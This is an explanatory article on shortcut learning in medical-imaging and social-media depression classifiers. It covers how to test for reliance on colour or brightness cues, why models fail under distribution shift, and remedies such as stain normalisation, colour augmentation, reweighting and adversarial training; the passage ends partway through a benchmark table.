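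The acne networks' performance varied even more with age, but Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning did not seem to be the main cause, since the correlation was not significant (p = 0.07). However, the correlation was almost as strong as the −0.22 that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the acne model may still rely to some extent on age.

A developer could apply the method to photos by making the second output predict average brightness, then checking whether the difference in errors between dark and bright photos grows as the network encodes more brightness. Because the test compares many newly trained networks, it would evaluate the training procedure rather than one finished model. It also does not measure the size of the shortcut's effect, and it becomes unreliable if the training settings do not produce networks that vary widely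 in how much brightness they encode. Training 125 networks may also be too expensive for developers of large models.

### Generate the same patient with a different cue

Some cues are too complicated to change with a simple edit. For example, multiplying pixel values can't turn an X-ray taken from the front into one taken from the back. A generative model can instead produce a **counterfactual image**, an estimate of how the same patient's image would have looked if one thing had been different.

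Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested whether effusion classifiers relied on the direction of the X-ray beam. Patients with severe effusion often can't stand, so staff are more likely to X-ray them from the front, and a network could use the direction to guess who is ill. The researchers trained ten classifiers, each with a different simulated strength of this link, then generated versions of test images with the opposite direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no link to 47% with the strongest. On real images, all ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84, which gave little indication of which ones depended heavily on the beam's direction.

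The 11% is an important reference point because that classifier had no reason to learn the shortcut. Some of its changes may come from flaws in the generated images. In a general test of the generator, a separate network recovered the original effusion status in 73% of images with a new beam direction, compared with 81% of images in which the generator had changed the patient's sex. The generator may sometimes have added or removed signs of fluid when it changed the beam direction, or the separate network may itself depend on the direction.

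In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the possible shortcut is another disease. The researchers' software adds a finding, such as a lung mass, to a normal chest X-ray. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 generated images realistic. For the six findings the researchers kept for later tests, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images.

Cooke and colleagues then gave such images to four existing X-ray models. Adding one finding tended to raise the models' estimates for the others. In one model, Ark+, for example, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, in which signs of any illness make a model more likely to report every illness.

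This interpretation is less certain because the generator often added an enlarged heart along with the finding it was prompted to add. It did so in 35% to 50% of images for most other findings, and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images may have been right. Similarly, a generator trained on data in which ill people's photos are dark may darken a photo when prompted only to add the illness.

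Researchers can also remove a cue inside the network, without generating an image. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this with a classifier for Parkinson's disease, using brain scans of 835 people from nine sites. They trained a generative model to estimate what the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer would have been without information about the site. When the classifier used these estimates, its AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing information about sex changed the AUC by only 0.004.

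Removing the cue goes further than a probe because it measures how much worse the classifier performs without it. The drop of 0.09 suggests that the classifier used the site. The drop would overstate this reliance if removing the site also removed some information about the disease, which could happen if, for instance, some sites had patients with more advanced Parkinson's.

All these tests start with a cue that somebody already suspects, but a generative model can help find cues nobody has suspected. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, the software changed one visual attribute at a time and ranked the attributes by their effect on a classifier. Clinicians and social scientists then tried to work out what each attribute meant.

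### Why heat maps are weak evidence here

Many developers check for shortcuts with a **heat map**, which colours each part of an image by its estimated importance to the model's output. A heat map can reveal that a model relies on a ruler or a tag by highlighting that object. A cue that covers the whole image, such as overall colour or brightness, has no specific location to highlight.

Suppose a model's output is the average brightness of a photo with 10,000 pixels. Every pixel has the same weight, 1/10,000, so a map of the weights is uniform. Some methods multiply each weight by the pixel's value, which makes the map a copy of the photo. If the photo contains a bright lamp, the lamp stands out on the map, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the model recognises lamps.

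Clark and colleagues found something similar in real networks. Besides the photos with altered lightness, they used photos of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. In one version of the training data, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, which made it a shortcut. In another it appeared on half of the photos of each animal, and in a third it didn't appear at all.

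Researchers applied five heat-map methods to the trained networks. The watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in a test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while its role in training, as a shortcut or an irrelevant mark, explained only 2% to 3%.

Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in lightened photos and less in darkened ones, regardless of the network's training data. The maps therefore mostly reflected the test photos, even though the networks behaved very differently. Without the shortcut, one group's AUC fell to 0.64, while the others stayed near 0.9. The fifth method, deconvolution, responded somewhat to whether lightness had been a shortcut. These experiments used one common type of convolutional network and the methods'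 default settings, so other combinations might do better.

Pahde and colleagues report better results in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), where they used semi-automated interpretability methods to find artefacts in four medical datasets and reduce models' reliance on them. Clark and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such successes. A heat map may highlight an artefact because it stands out visually, and the artefact may also happen to be a shortcut. This coincidence would be less likely with brightness.

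OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tries to get more out of heat maps by comparing three networks. For the effusion example, these are the network under test, a reference network trained on balanced data and a network trained to predict patients' sex. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a heat map from each network for every test image.
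2. Divide the maps into regions and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how closely the tested network's ranking matches the sex network's, after removing whatever the reference network's ranking can explain.

A strong match suggests that the tested network uses the same parts of the image that a network would use to determine a patient's sex. For the heavily biased X-ray networks, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell as the researchers added patients who did not fit the link between sex and effusion.

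The comparison addresses part of Clark's objection. A bright or sharp-edged area should be marked as important in all three networks, and the reference network helps remove that shared effect. But the method works only if the maps depend at least partly on what a network has learned.

The researchers also claim that OSCAR can distinguish local cues from diffuse ones. As the training data became more balanced, the correlation became negative in photographs of faces, where they used gender as a cue for hair colour, and generally moved towards zero in X-rays. They suggest that gender cues are concentrated in parts of the face, whereas the shadow of breast tissue spreads across a chest X-ray. They acknowledge that they can't be certain, and one of the two X-ray networks seemed to use more local cues than the other.

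Even if they are right, a uniform change in brightness is a harder case than breast tissue, which affects some regions of the image more than others. OSCAR also requires aligned images, in which the same region always shows roughly the same part of the body. Chest X-rays approximately meet this condition, but Instagram photos don't, because their subjects vary from dinners to dogs to beaches.

### Test the model somewhere else

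External validation means testing a model on people, sites or devices that played no part in building it. Unlike the other tests, it does not require anyone to guess the cue in advance. In the study of tissue slides, testing the model on slides from hospitals not used to build it exposed the problem, although nobody had listed every difference between the hospitals' slides. External validation also measures how well the model works for new patients, which a clinic needs to know.

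A lower score at a new site may also arise because the cases there are milder or the doctors apply the label differently. A developer can follow up with the tests above, for example by adjusting the new images' colours to match the old ones and checking whether the score recovers.

A good score at one new site can be misleading because the shortcut may work there too. Doctors at many clinics mark suspicious moles with purple ink, so a melanoma model that relies on ink could score well at a second clinic and still fail on photos patients take of their own unmarked moles.

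In new data, the cue may be absent rather than misleading. In the experiment with animals and vehicles, the networks that relied on lightness had an AUC of 0.87 on photos of equal lightness, close to the 0.90 of networks that had never learned the shortcut. A developer who tested them only on photos with one standard exposure might accept that small loss. Their AUC fell to 0.64 only when lightness varied independently of the class.

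Testing at more sites helps if the sites differ from one another. If a shortcut works at 70% of hospitals, a model that depends on it would pass at one randomly chosen hospital 70% of the time, at all three of three 34% of the time and at all five of five 17% of the time. Testing at three hospitals that share a scanner supplier and an imaging protocol may be little more informative than testing at one. A single site where the cue is reversed, such as a clinic that puts ink beside harmless moles and leaves melanomas unmarked, would be a much harder test than several similar sites.

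## Why can such a model fail when users, platforms or cameras change?

A melanoma model can pass its tests at several clinics and still fail a year later if, for example, the clinics buy new cameras or their doctors stop marking suspicious moles with ink. Such distribution shifts, in which new data differ from the training data, also occur between hospitals and between photos taken five years apart on the same app.

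Three kinds of change matter for a model that predicts depression from photos:

- **The images shift.** A new camera or app changes the pixel values of people's photos, whether they are ill or healthy.
- **The base rate shifts.** Depression becomes more or less common among the users, which changes the precision of the model's flags.
- **The link shifts.** The difference between ill and healthy people's photos grows, shrinks or reverses.

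The base rate sets the odds of depression before anyone looks at a photo. The link between the cue and depression sets the likelihood ratio, which multiplies those odds when the photo contains the cue. Either the base rate or the link can change while the other stays the same.

### A brighter camera

In an invented example, a classifier labels a user-day "depressed" if its average brightness is below 0.541, halfway between the two groups' averages in the Instagram study. Everyone then buys a phone whose camera raises average brightness by 0.05, about four times the 0.012 difference between the study's groups.

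If brightness follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 0.14, the classifier flags these shares of user-days:

| | Old phone | New phone |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Healthy | 48.3% | 34.5% |

The new phone changes the label of about 14 in every 100 user-days, although nobody's mood or taste has changed. The gap between the groups is still about three percentage points, so the classifier distinguishes them about as poorly as before. A developer who knew about the camera could undo the label changes by raising the cut-off by 0.05.

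That repair works only because everyone switched. If 44% of depressed people and 20% of healthy people own the new phone, the phone raises the depressed group's average brightness by 0.022 and the healthy group's by 0.010, which removes the original gap of 0.012. If the ownership figures are reversed, the gap doubles, and the classifier seems to get better at detecting depression when it is partly detecting the old phones that more of the depressed group still use.

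### A filter comes into fashion

In a second invented example, a black-and-white filter appears on 12% of depressed users' photos and 6% of healthy users' photos. The likelihood ratio is 12/6, or 2, so finding the filter on a photo doubles the odds that it came from a depressed user. If 20% of all photos come from depressed users, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%.

The filter then becomes fashionable among healthy users, until it appears on 12% of their photos too. The ratio is now 1, so a filtered photo is no more likely than an unfiltered one to come from a depressed user. Among 1,000 photos, a model that still treats the filter as a sign of depression correctly flags 24, as it did before, but its false alarms rise from 48 to 96. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, because both groups now use the filter equally often.

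These percentages are of a realistic size. Guntuku and colleagues found that 4.99% of the pictures posted by their Twitter users were greyscale.

The fashion would do even more damage to an estimate of how common depression is. The filter's share of all photos rises from 7.2% to 12%. A researcher who assumed that the old link still held would estimate the share of photos from depressed users as

(filter's share of all photos − 0.06) / (0.12 − 0.06)

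This gives the correct figure of 20% at the start. The true figure stays at 20%, but the estimate rises to 50% when 9% of photos have the filter and to 100% when 12% do.

### Why people filter photos

People use filters for many reasons, and these can change while their mental health stays the same. *Why We Filter Our Photos and How It Impacts Engagement* (Bakhshi, Shamma and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 15 users of Flickr's mobile app and an analysis of 7.6 million Flickr photos. In an article for The Next Web (2015), the researchers explain that serious hobbyists use filters to correct a photo or adjust particular colours, while casual photographers add artificial vintage effects to make their pictures more playful and unique. An effect that people choose because it looks unusual may lose its appeal once everyone uses it.

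None of these motives has to do with low mood, although 15 interviews could easily miss a motive that people prefer not to mention.

Filtered photos also received more views and comments. The regression in the Instagram depression study used comments as one of its nine measures, so a fashion for filters could affect several of the model's inputs at once. Whether filters increase engagement seems to depend on the subject. *Filtered Food and Nofilter Landscapes in Online Photography* examined 4.9 million Flickr images and found that photos of food and people attracted more engagement with filters, while natural scenes and night photos did better without them. Users who noticed this might leave their night photos dark simply because other people liked them that way.

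### What has changed since 2016

Reece and Danforth collected their Instagram data in early 2016. The following year Meta, Instagram's owner, launched Spark, a platform that let outside creators build augmented-reality effects, which add to or alter what the camera records. By 2020, more than 400,000 creators had used it to publish millions of effects for Facebook and Instagram, according to Social Media Today. On 27 August 2024, Meta (2024) announced that it would remove third-party effects on 14 January 2025 but keep its own.

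Millions of possible edits therefore appeared and disappeared after the study's data collection. A model trained in 2016 had no examples of them, while one trained in 2022 could have learned to rely on effects that people could no longer apply three years later. The announcement covered augmented-reality effects, not simple colour presets such as Inkwell.

Phone cameras have changed too. Many phones now combine several exposures of a dark scene into one brighter picture, so a photo of dinner in a dim restaurant may no longer fall below a brightness cut-off. This processing brightens night scenes much more than daylight ones, so subtracting a constant from every photo's brightness would not undo it. If depressed people did take more of their photos in the evening, the processing would brighten their photos more than other people's, shrinking the gap in brightness between the groups and weakening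 the link between dark photos and depression.

AI tools can now restyle a whole photo from a short written request. The resulting colours depend partly on the software and its training data, so they are weaker evidence about what the user saw or felt.

Many people also now post short videos instead of photos. The Instagram study computed one average brightness per photo, but a video contains hundreds of frames, so a developer has to decide whether to use the cover image, the average across frames or something else. The photos people still post may not be typical of what they used to photograph. If people film concerts and parties but still photograph landscapes, their photos will become brighter on average even though they go to the same places.

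These changes have become harder to measure because platforms such as Twitter and Reddit have restricted researchers' access to data. Researchers can still ask users to share their own posts, as Reece and Danforth did, but the people who agree now may differ from those who agreed in 2016.

### When people know about the screening

People may also change their photos on purpose. If an employer screened applicants' photos for depression, applicants who knew that dark pictures counted against them could brighten every photo. The cue would then fail most often for those with the strongest reason to hide their illness. Others might post gloomier pictures in the hope that someone would offer help.

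People have a motive to hide a mental illness online. *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) cites research in which people who had disclosed one online worried about their jobs, their relationships and hostile messages. But the effect on photo colours is an untested prediction. The Instagram study collected pictures that participants had posted before they joined, so it cannot show how people post when they expect a model to assess them.

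### Text models on other platforms and in other countries

No study appears to have trained a model on photo colours from one period and tested it on photos from a later one. Reece and Danforth's data covered several years, so they could have trained a model on the older photos and tested it on newer photos from different people. The available measurements of how performance changes over time come from models that use text or internet searches.

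*Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) tested models that detect depression from posts on several platforms. Models trained on one platform performed substantially worse on another. The researchers also found unreliable confounders that can make a model look better than it is.

Newer language models still have this problem. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* used 19,800 posts and comments from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. Its best model, MentalBERT, reached an F1 of 0.918, but scores fell consistently when the test data came from a different platform.

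A change of users can affect a model's performance even on one platform. *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models* (2024) tested depression models on Twitter users from seven countries and found that they did worse for users in the Global South than in the Global North. Pretrained language models generalised better than logistic regression. For photo colours, the nearest comparison is the study of Brazilian students, in which higher saturation made a prediction of depression more likely, not less.

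### Nine years of tweets

*Then and Now* tested how well depression models perform over time. It used people who had disclosed a depression diagnosis on Twitter by 2015 and a comparison group. Harrigian and Dredze collected the same people's later tweets and divided the posts into three periods. They trained a simple word-based model on each period and tested it on different people in all three, repeating this 1,000 times. The table gives the average AUC.

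| Training period | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The oldest model scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower on later tweets. But models trained on those later tweets did no better on them, so outdated vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

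The labels may have become outdated instead. For each person, a researcher read up to 30 tweets that had most increased the model's estimate of depression. In the depression group, 164 of 215 people (76%) showed at least some evidence of depression in the first period. The share fell to 49 of 107 (46%) in the second and 31 of 79 (39%) in the third. Other readers agreed only moderately with these judgements.

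If the labels had decayed that much, the AUC should have fallen further. Suppose the model ranked people who showed evidence of depression above the comparison group with an AUC of *A*, and ranked the rest of the depression group no better than chance. In the first period, 0.76 × *A* + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.71, so *A* is about 0.78. With the same *A*, the AUC in the last period would be 0.39 × 0.78 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.61, but it was actually 0.69.

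The model may therefore have recognised something more lasting than depression. Harrigian and Dredze suspect it was personality, since people in the depression group often wrote openly about sex, family conflict and drugs. People who announce a diagnosis on Twitter are probably more willing than most to share private matters, and this trait could persist after the depression ends. The researchers also noticed many fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles in the depression group and unusually many horoscopes in the comparison group. They filtered out such tweets before measuring performance, but other accidental differences could have remained.

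A steady score over time is weak evidence that a model measures the condition. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) found that average risk scores in several Reddit communities stayed fairly stable from January 2024 to July 2025, and presents this as useful for monitoring. This stability suggests that the scores are not erratic, but it doesn't show that they measure depression, because a program that gave every post the same score would also be stable.

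### When a cue changes its meaning

In *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) studied words whose meanings change. Such words can cause **concept shift**, a change in the probability of a label given the same input. For example, "lonely" may be a weaker sign of depression around Valentine's Day, when more people use it to talk about romance. The brighter camera also causes concept shift by this definition, because a recorded brightness of 0.54 no longer implies the same probability of depression.

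On one Twitter dataset, a model trained on posts from 2012–2013 had an F1 of 0.746 on the following year's posts and 0.699 on posts from 2015–2016. The decline disappeared when the researchers restricted the model to words that were common in both the training and test periods, with an F1 of 0.759 on the earlier test posts and 0.775 on the later ones. Performance on Reddit barely changed over time even without this restriction.

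The researchers also measured how stable each word's meaning was. For each period, they listed the words used in contexts most similar to that word's, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Models that used only the most stable words often did as well as other models or better. A photo study could similarly check whether dark pictures still show the same kinds of scene.

One study estimated how depression changed during the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing Twitter and Reddit users in March to July 2019 with users in the same months of 2020. Models with slightly different vocabularies did almost equally well on old data but gave very different estimates. For one dataset, the estimated changes in prevalence differed by nearly 10 percentage points, and in some cases the choice of vocabulary determined whether depression seemed to have risen or fallen.

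Many of the unstable words had acquired a pandemic meaning. "Panic" often referred to panic buying, "isolated" to quarantine and "cuts" to the economy. Lockdowns could have had a similar effect on photos by keeping people indoors whether or not they were depressed.

### From Twitter users to patients

The largest measured failure came from a change in the people and their labels. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained four models to recognise schizophrenia from posts. Three used substitutes for a clinical diagnosis. The first treated everyone who followed a support organisation's Twitter account as ill, the second used people who said on Twitter that they had schizophrenia, and the third used only such statements that psychiatrists judged genuine. The fourth model was trained on patients with a clinical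 diagnosis.

The researchers first evaluated each model by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same dataset for testing. They then tested all four on 20 patients and nine healthy people whose posts had not been used to train any of the models.

| Source of training labels | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, new patients and healthy people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
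|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Own statement | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Statement judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means it usually ranked healthy people above patients. It had learned to treat words such as "illness" and "mental health" as signs of schizophrenia, and swearing as a sign of health. The followers of a support organisation include carers, professionals and campaigners, who may write about mental illness more than patients do. The model trained on the statements judged genuine missed one patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

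The test does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the platform changed too. The substitute labels came with Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts in the patient dataset came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues considered the language on the two platforms similar enough to combine. The measured similarity was 0.98 for patients but only 0.84 for healthy people. Later, using a related measure, they treated a similarity of 0.907 between two datasets as evidence of a shift.

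Platform was also linked to diagnosis within the patient dataset. Of the 88 patients, 73 provided Facebook data, compared with 32 of the 55 healthy people. A program using only the platform each person's posts came from could reach an AUC of about 0.62. This may have helped the model trained on patients, because its training data contained the same pattern. The test group was tiny, so one unusual healthy person could change the AUC by as much as 0.11.

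The results are still a good reason to distrust a high cross-validation score when the labels are substitutes for a diagnosis. The Instagram study had better labels than the three Twitter models, but it did not test its model on a separate group of patients. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) lists the clinical and real-world validity of such models among the important questions this research raises.

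### The warning from Google Flu Trends

In *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, Reece and Danforth warn that models of this sort "degrade without frequent calibration" and that readers should not treat the findings as "enduring facts". They cite *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014).

Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu in the United States from people's searches. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. Lazer and colleagues suggested that changes to Google's search engine, such as recommending health-related searches to users, had contributed to the error. Searches about flu could therefore increase without more people having flu, just as the colour and brightness of photos could change because a filter became popular, without more people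 being depressed.

They also found that combining the search data with official figures from a few weeks earlier gave much better estimates. Flu researchers could do this because American health authorities published new figures every week, but nobody publishes weekly figures on how many users of a photo app are depressed.

### What recalibration requires

Recalibration can repair some of these failures, but the data it needs depend on what has changed.

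If only the images have shifted, new photos without labels may be enough to correct the model. In the camera example, the developer could measure the rise in average brightness and raise the cut-off by the same amount. This assumes that nothing else changed the average, such as the season or the people using the app. Adjusting the cut-off can also hide a real change in health. If the developer keeps resetting it so that the model always flags 20% of users, that share will stay the same even if depression becomes more common.

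If only the base rate has shifted, the developer can multiply all the predicted odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. Moving from the Instagram study's base rate of 53.5% to the 21.9% among the doctors' patients would mean multiplying by about 0.24. A trustworthy estimate of the new base rate has to come from a survey or clinical records rather than from the model.

Researchers can also correct for a change in who uses a platform. *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2023) estimated depression and anxiety in US counties from posts, and reweighted users' scores to better match each county's demographics. Reweighting could also help if an app's users became younger. It improves estimates for a population but not predictions for individuals, and it fails if the link between colour and depression changes within an age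 group.

When the link between a photo's colour or brightness and mental health may have changed, the developer needs new photos from people whose current mental health is known. Old labels are a poor substitute, as the Twitter study showed with models trained on new tweets and old diagnoses.

The number of people depends on the size of the difference. Suppose a team wanted to check whether the Instagram study's saturation gap of 0.009 still existed, using the rough estimate of 0.046 for how much average saturation varies between people. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

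2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.046 / 0.009)² ≈ 410 people

That is about 820 people in total, almost five times the number in the original study, and the team would have to recruit and assess a new group each time it repeated the check. A larger difference would be much easier to monitor. Detecting the invented filter difference of 12% against 6% would take about 350 photos from each group, if every photo came from a different person.

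A screening service could collect some of these labels by giving a questionnaire to everyone the model flags. That would measure precision but not how many depressed people the model misses. To measure that, the service would also have to question a random sample of the people the model did not flag, and enough of them would have to agree to answer.

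## Can a model be stopped from relying on colour and brightness?

Developers can often make a model rely much less on a known colour cue by changing how they collect the images, prepare them or train the model. Most of these methods leave some trace of the cue, and some also remove signs of disease.

### Collecting comparable images

The most direct remedy is to collect images in which colour and brightness do not predict the label. A skin cancer team could photograph malignant and harmless moles in the same clinics, with the same cameras and without ink marks on the skin. A team studying depression could recruit ill and healthy people of similar age and gender through the same survey, and compare photos taken with similar phones and posted in the same months.

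A team can't match its groups on everything, so it should also record the device, site, date, filter and demographics for each image. Several of the later remedies need this information. For example, Reece and Danforth did not record gender for their depressed participants, so nobody can now balance the two groups by gender.

Matching after collection can mean discarding most of the images. If one hospital supplied 900 images of ill people and 100 of healthy people, and another supplied the reverse, a team that kept equal numbers of ill and healthy people from each hospital, with the same total from both, would use only 400 of its 2,000 images. This may still be worthwhile. Müller and Berens cite earlier work on COVID-19 X-rays in which a smaller, carefully chosen dataset produced models that did better on new data. In a widely used collection, almost all the positive X-rays had come from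 a single source.

### Making the colours alike

If the images already exist, a developer can adjust their colours to match a reference image. Pathologists call this **stain normalisation**. Reinhard's method, one of the simplest, has four steps:

1. Convert each pixel from red, green and blue to three other numbers: lightness, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow.
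2. Calculate the average and standard deviation of each number over the whole image, and do the same for the reference image.
3. For each pixel, subtract the image's average, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by the reference's standard deviation and add the reference's average.
4. Convert the result back to red, green and blue.

Suppose a pixel has a lightness of 50 in an image with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so it is one standard deviation darker than average. If the reference has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, the pixel's new lightness is 70 − 15 = 55.

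The method lightens a dark image regardless of why it is dark. A slide may be dark because a technician left it in the dye too long or because it is full of tightly packed tumour nuclei.

Hospitals can remain identifiable after normalisation because adding the same constant to every pixel, or multiplying every pixel by the same constant, does not change how strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated. Slightly blurred images from one scanner, for example, will still be blurred. In breast cancer slides, Howard and colleagues found that texture differed more between hospitals than average colour did, whichever normalisation method they used.

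Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested normalisation with foundation models and slides from two Dutch hospitals. For most of the models, a simple classifier using their internal numbers could still identify the hospital with over 97% accuracy after normalisation.

Normalisation can still improve diagnosis. Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *SemaNorm*, trained a network to detect tumours on slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from another:

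| Normalisation | Accuracy at the new hospital | Cell nuclei found again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | – |
| Reinhard | 83.2% | 84% |
| Macenko | 85.7% | 88% |
| SemaNorm | 91.6% | 94% |

Macenko's method estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains and then redraws the image with the dye colours of a reference image. SemaNorm is a small neural network that learns to undo random colour changes and is penalised for altering the cells. The researchers deliberately chose a diagnostic network that is sensitive to stain, so the gains may be smaller for other networks.

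The last column comes from a different set of slides and shows how many nuclei a detection program matched before and after normalisation. Reinhard's method recolours pixels without moving them, so the nuclei the program no longer matched were still in the images. The new colours had changed what the program could detect, and could affect a diagnostic network in the same way. This may be why normalisation improved the classification of images from new sources in only some of the tests in *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025).

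### Removing colour altogether

Converting images to greyscale removes hue and saturation but keeps differences in brightness. In greyscale, most of the difference between Instagram photos with and without the Inkwell filter would disappear, but the dark photos would still be dark.

Converting images to greyscale does not fully hide a stain either. In Howard and colleagues' test with an artificial staining defect, it lowered the networks' AUC more than any other method, but only from 1.00 to 0.934.

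For some tasks, a model loses little without colour. In *Structure over color*, Dalton, Ellis and Rakha (2026) concluded that most of the information for grading breast cancer is in the greyscale structure of the tissue. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* reports that its best combination of greyscale method and network raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.87 on slides from another centre.

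### Varying the colours during training

**Colour augmentation** keeps images in colour but randomly changes the colours each time the network sees an image during training. The label stays the same, so colour becomes less useful for predicting it.

In 2019, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues, in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared this approach with normalisation and greyscale. They trained 760 networks for four tasks, such as finding cancer cells in lymph nodes, using slides from one Dutch hospital. They then tested the networks on nine sets of images with different staining, nearly all from other laboratories. Averaging their published AUCs over the nine sets gives this comparison:

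| Colours of the images | Only rotations and flips | Plus changes to shape, noise, brightness and contrast | Plus changes to the stain colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Normalised (Macenko) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Greyscale | 0.86 | 0.94 | Not tested |

Normalisation and greyscale both helped a great deal when nothing else varied the colours. But the networks did best when training used the original colours and varied them strongly. The small lead over greyscale suggests that colour contained some useful information, though not much for these four tasks.

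Augmentation also requires no extra processing once the model is in use, whereas every new slide must be normalised. In the 2019 tests, normalisation took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours per slide, depending on the method.

Augmentation weakens a cue without removing it. Suppose the average brightness is about 0.5, one hospital's images are darker than another's by 0.05 on average, and brightness varies within each hospital with a standard deviation of 0.02. Brightness alone would identify the hospital with an AUC of about 0.96. Multiplying each image's brightness by a random factor between 0.65 and 1.35, the range Tellez and colleagues used, lowers the AUC to about 0.63. The average gap between the hospitals does not change, but the random variation hides most of it.

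Larger colour changes would hide more of the original colour, but *MorphGen* (2025) warns that excessive changes create unnatural colours that can harm performance. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes measuring how much stains vary between hospitals, then training the model on the most difficult changes within that range.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

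If a dataset contains some images in which the cue and the label disagree, a developer can make them count for more. Kömen and colleagues created a suitable example from the two Dutch hospitals when they studied how a link between hospital and diagnosis misleads a model. They did not reweight the images, but the calculation is simple:

| Training images | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
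| Hospital A, tumour | 12,500 | 0.6 | 7,500 |
| Hospital A, normal | 2,500 | 3 | 7,500 |
| Hospital B, tumour | 2,500 | 3 | 7,500 |
| Hospital B, normal | 12,500 | 0.6 | 7,500 |

Before weighting, the rule "hospital A means tumour" is right for 83% of the images. After weighting, it is right for 50% of the weighted total, so it no longer helps the model. Oversampling, which repeats the rare images several times during training, has much the same effect.

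Weighting makes the model depend heavily on a few images. By a standard formula, the 30,000 weighted images contain about as much information as 16,700 equally weighted ones. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers took 2,500 images from each slide, so each rare group appears to come from a single slide. A network could memorise that slide's peculiarities instead of learning what tumours look like.

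Reweighting cannot help when a group has no images. In the most extreme version of the experiment, every tumour image in the training set came from hospital A and every normal one from hospital B. Classifiers that had been over 90% accurate after balanced training did worse than guessing on test images with the opposite pattern. Stain normalisation improved their accuracy, but it was still below chance.

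### Training the network to discard the cue

Other methods change what the network learns from the images. In **adversarial training**, one part of the network predicts the disease from its internal numbers while another part, the adversary, tries to predict the cue from the same numbers. The developer trains the shared layers to minimise

error in predicting the disease − λ × error in predicting the cue

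Because of the minus sign, training changes the shared layers in ways that make the adversary's predictions worse. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. A larger λ removes more of the cue, but it can also remove signs of disease that resemble the cue.

**Disentangling** keeps the cue but stores it separately. The network summarises each image in two sets of numbers, using one to predict the disease and the other to predict the cue. A penalty discourages the two sets from containing the same information. Müller and Berens compared three penalties:

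- *Distance correlation* takes pairs of images and checks whether those that are far apart in one set of numbers are also far apart in the other. It is zero only if the two sets are independent.
- *Mutual information* measures how much one set reveals about the other. An additional network has to estimate it, which makes training slow.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* measures whether the two sets have similar distributions.

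The third penalty would fail to penalise two identical copies of the same numbers, because they have the same distribution, even though each copy can be predicted perfectly from the other.

### The Müller and Berens benchmark

Müller and Berens tested these methods on three image collections and imposed a strong link between the label and a second property in each:

| Images | Label to predict | Linked property |
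|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
| Scans of the retina | Drusen, small deposits under the retina | An artificial filter that imitates scanner noise |

The property matched the label in 95% of the training images, which were selected to create this link. For example, most of the X-rays showed men with fluid or women without it. One test set reversed the link, so that 95% of its images had combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the average AUC on these reversed sets over five training runs.

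| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
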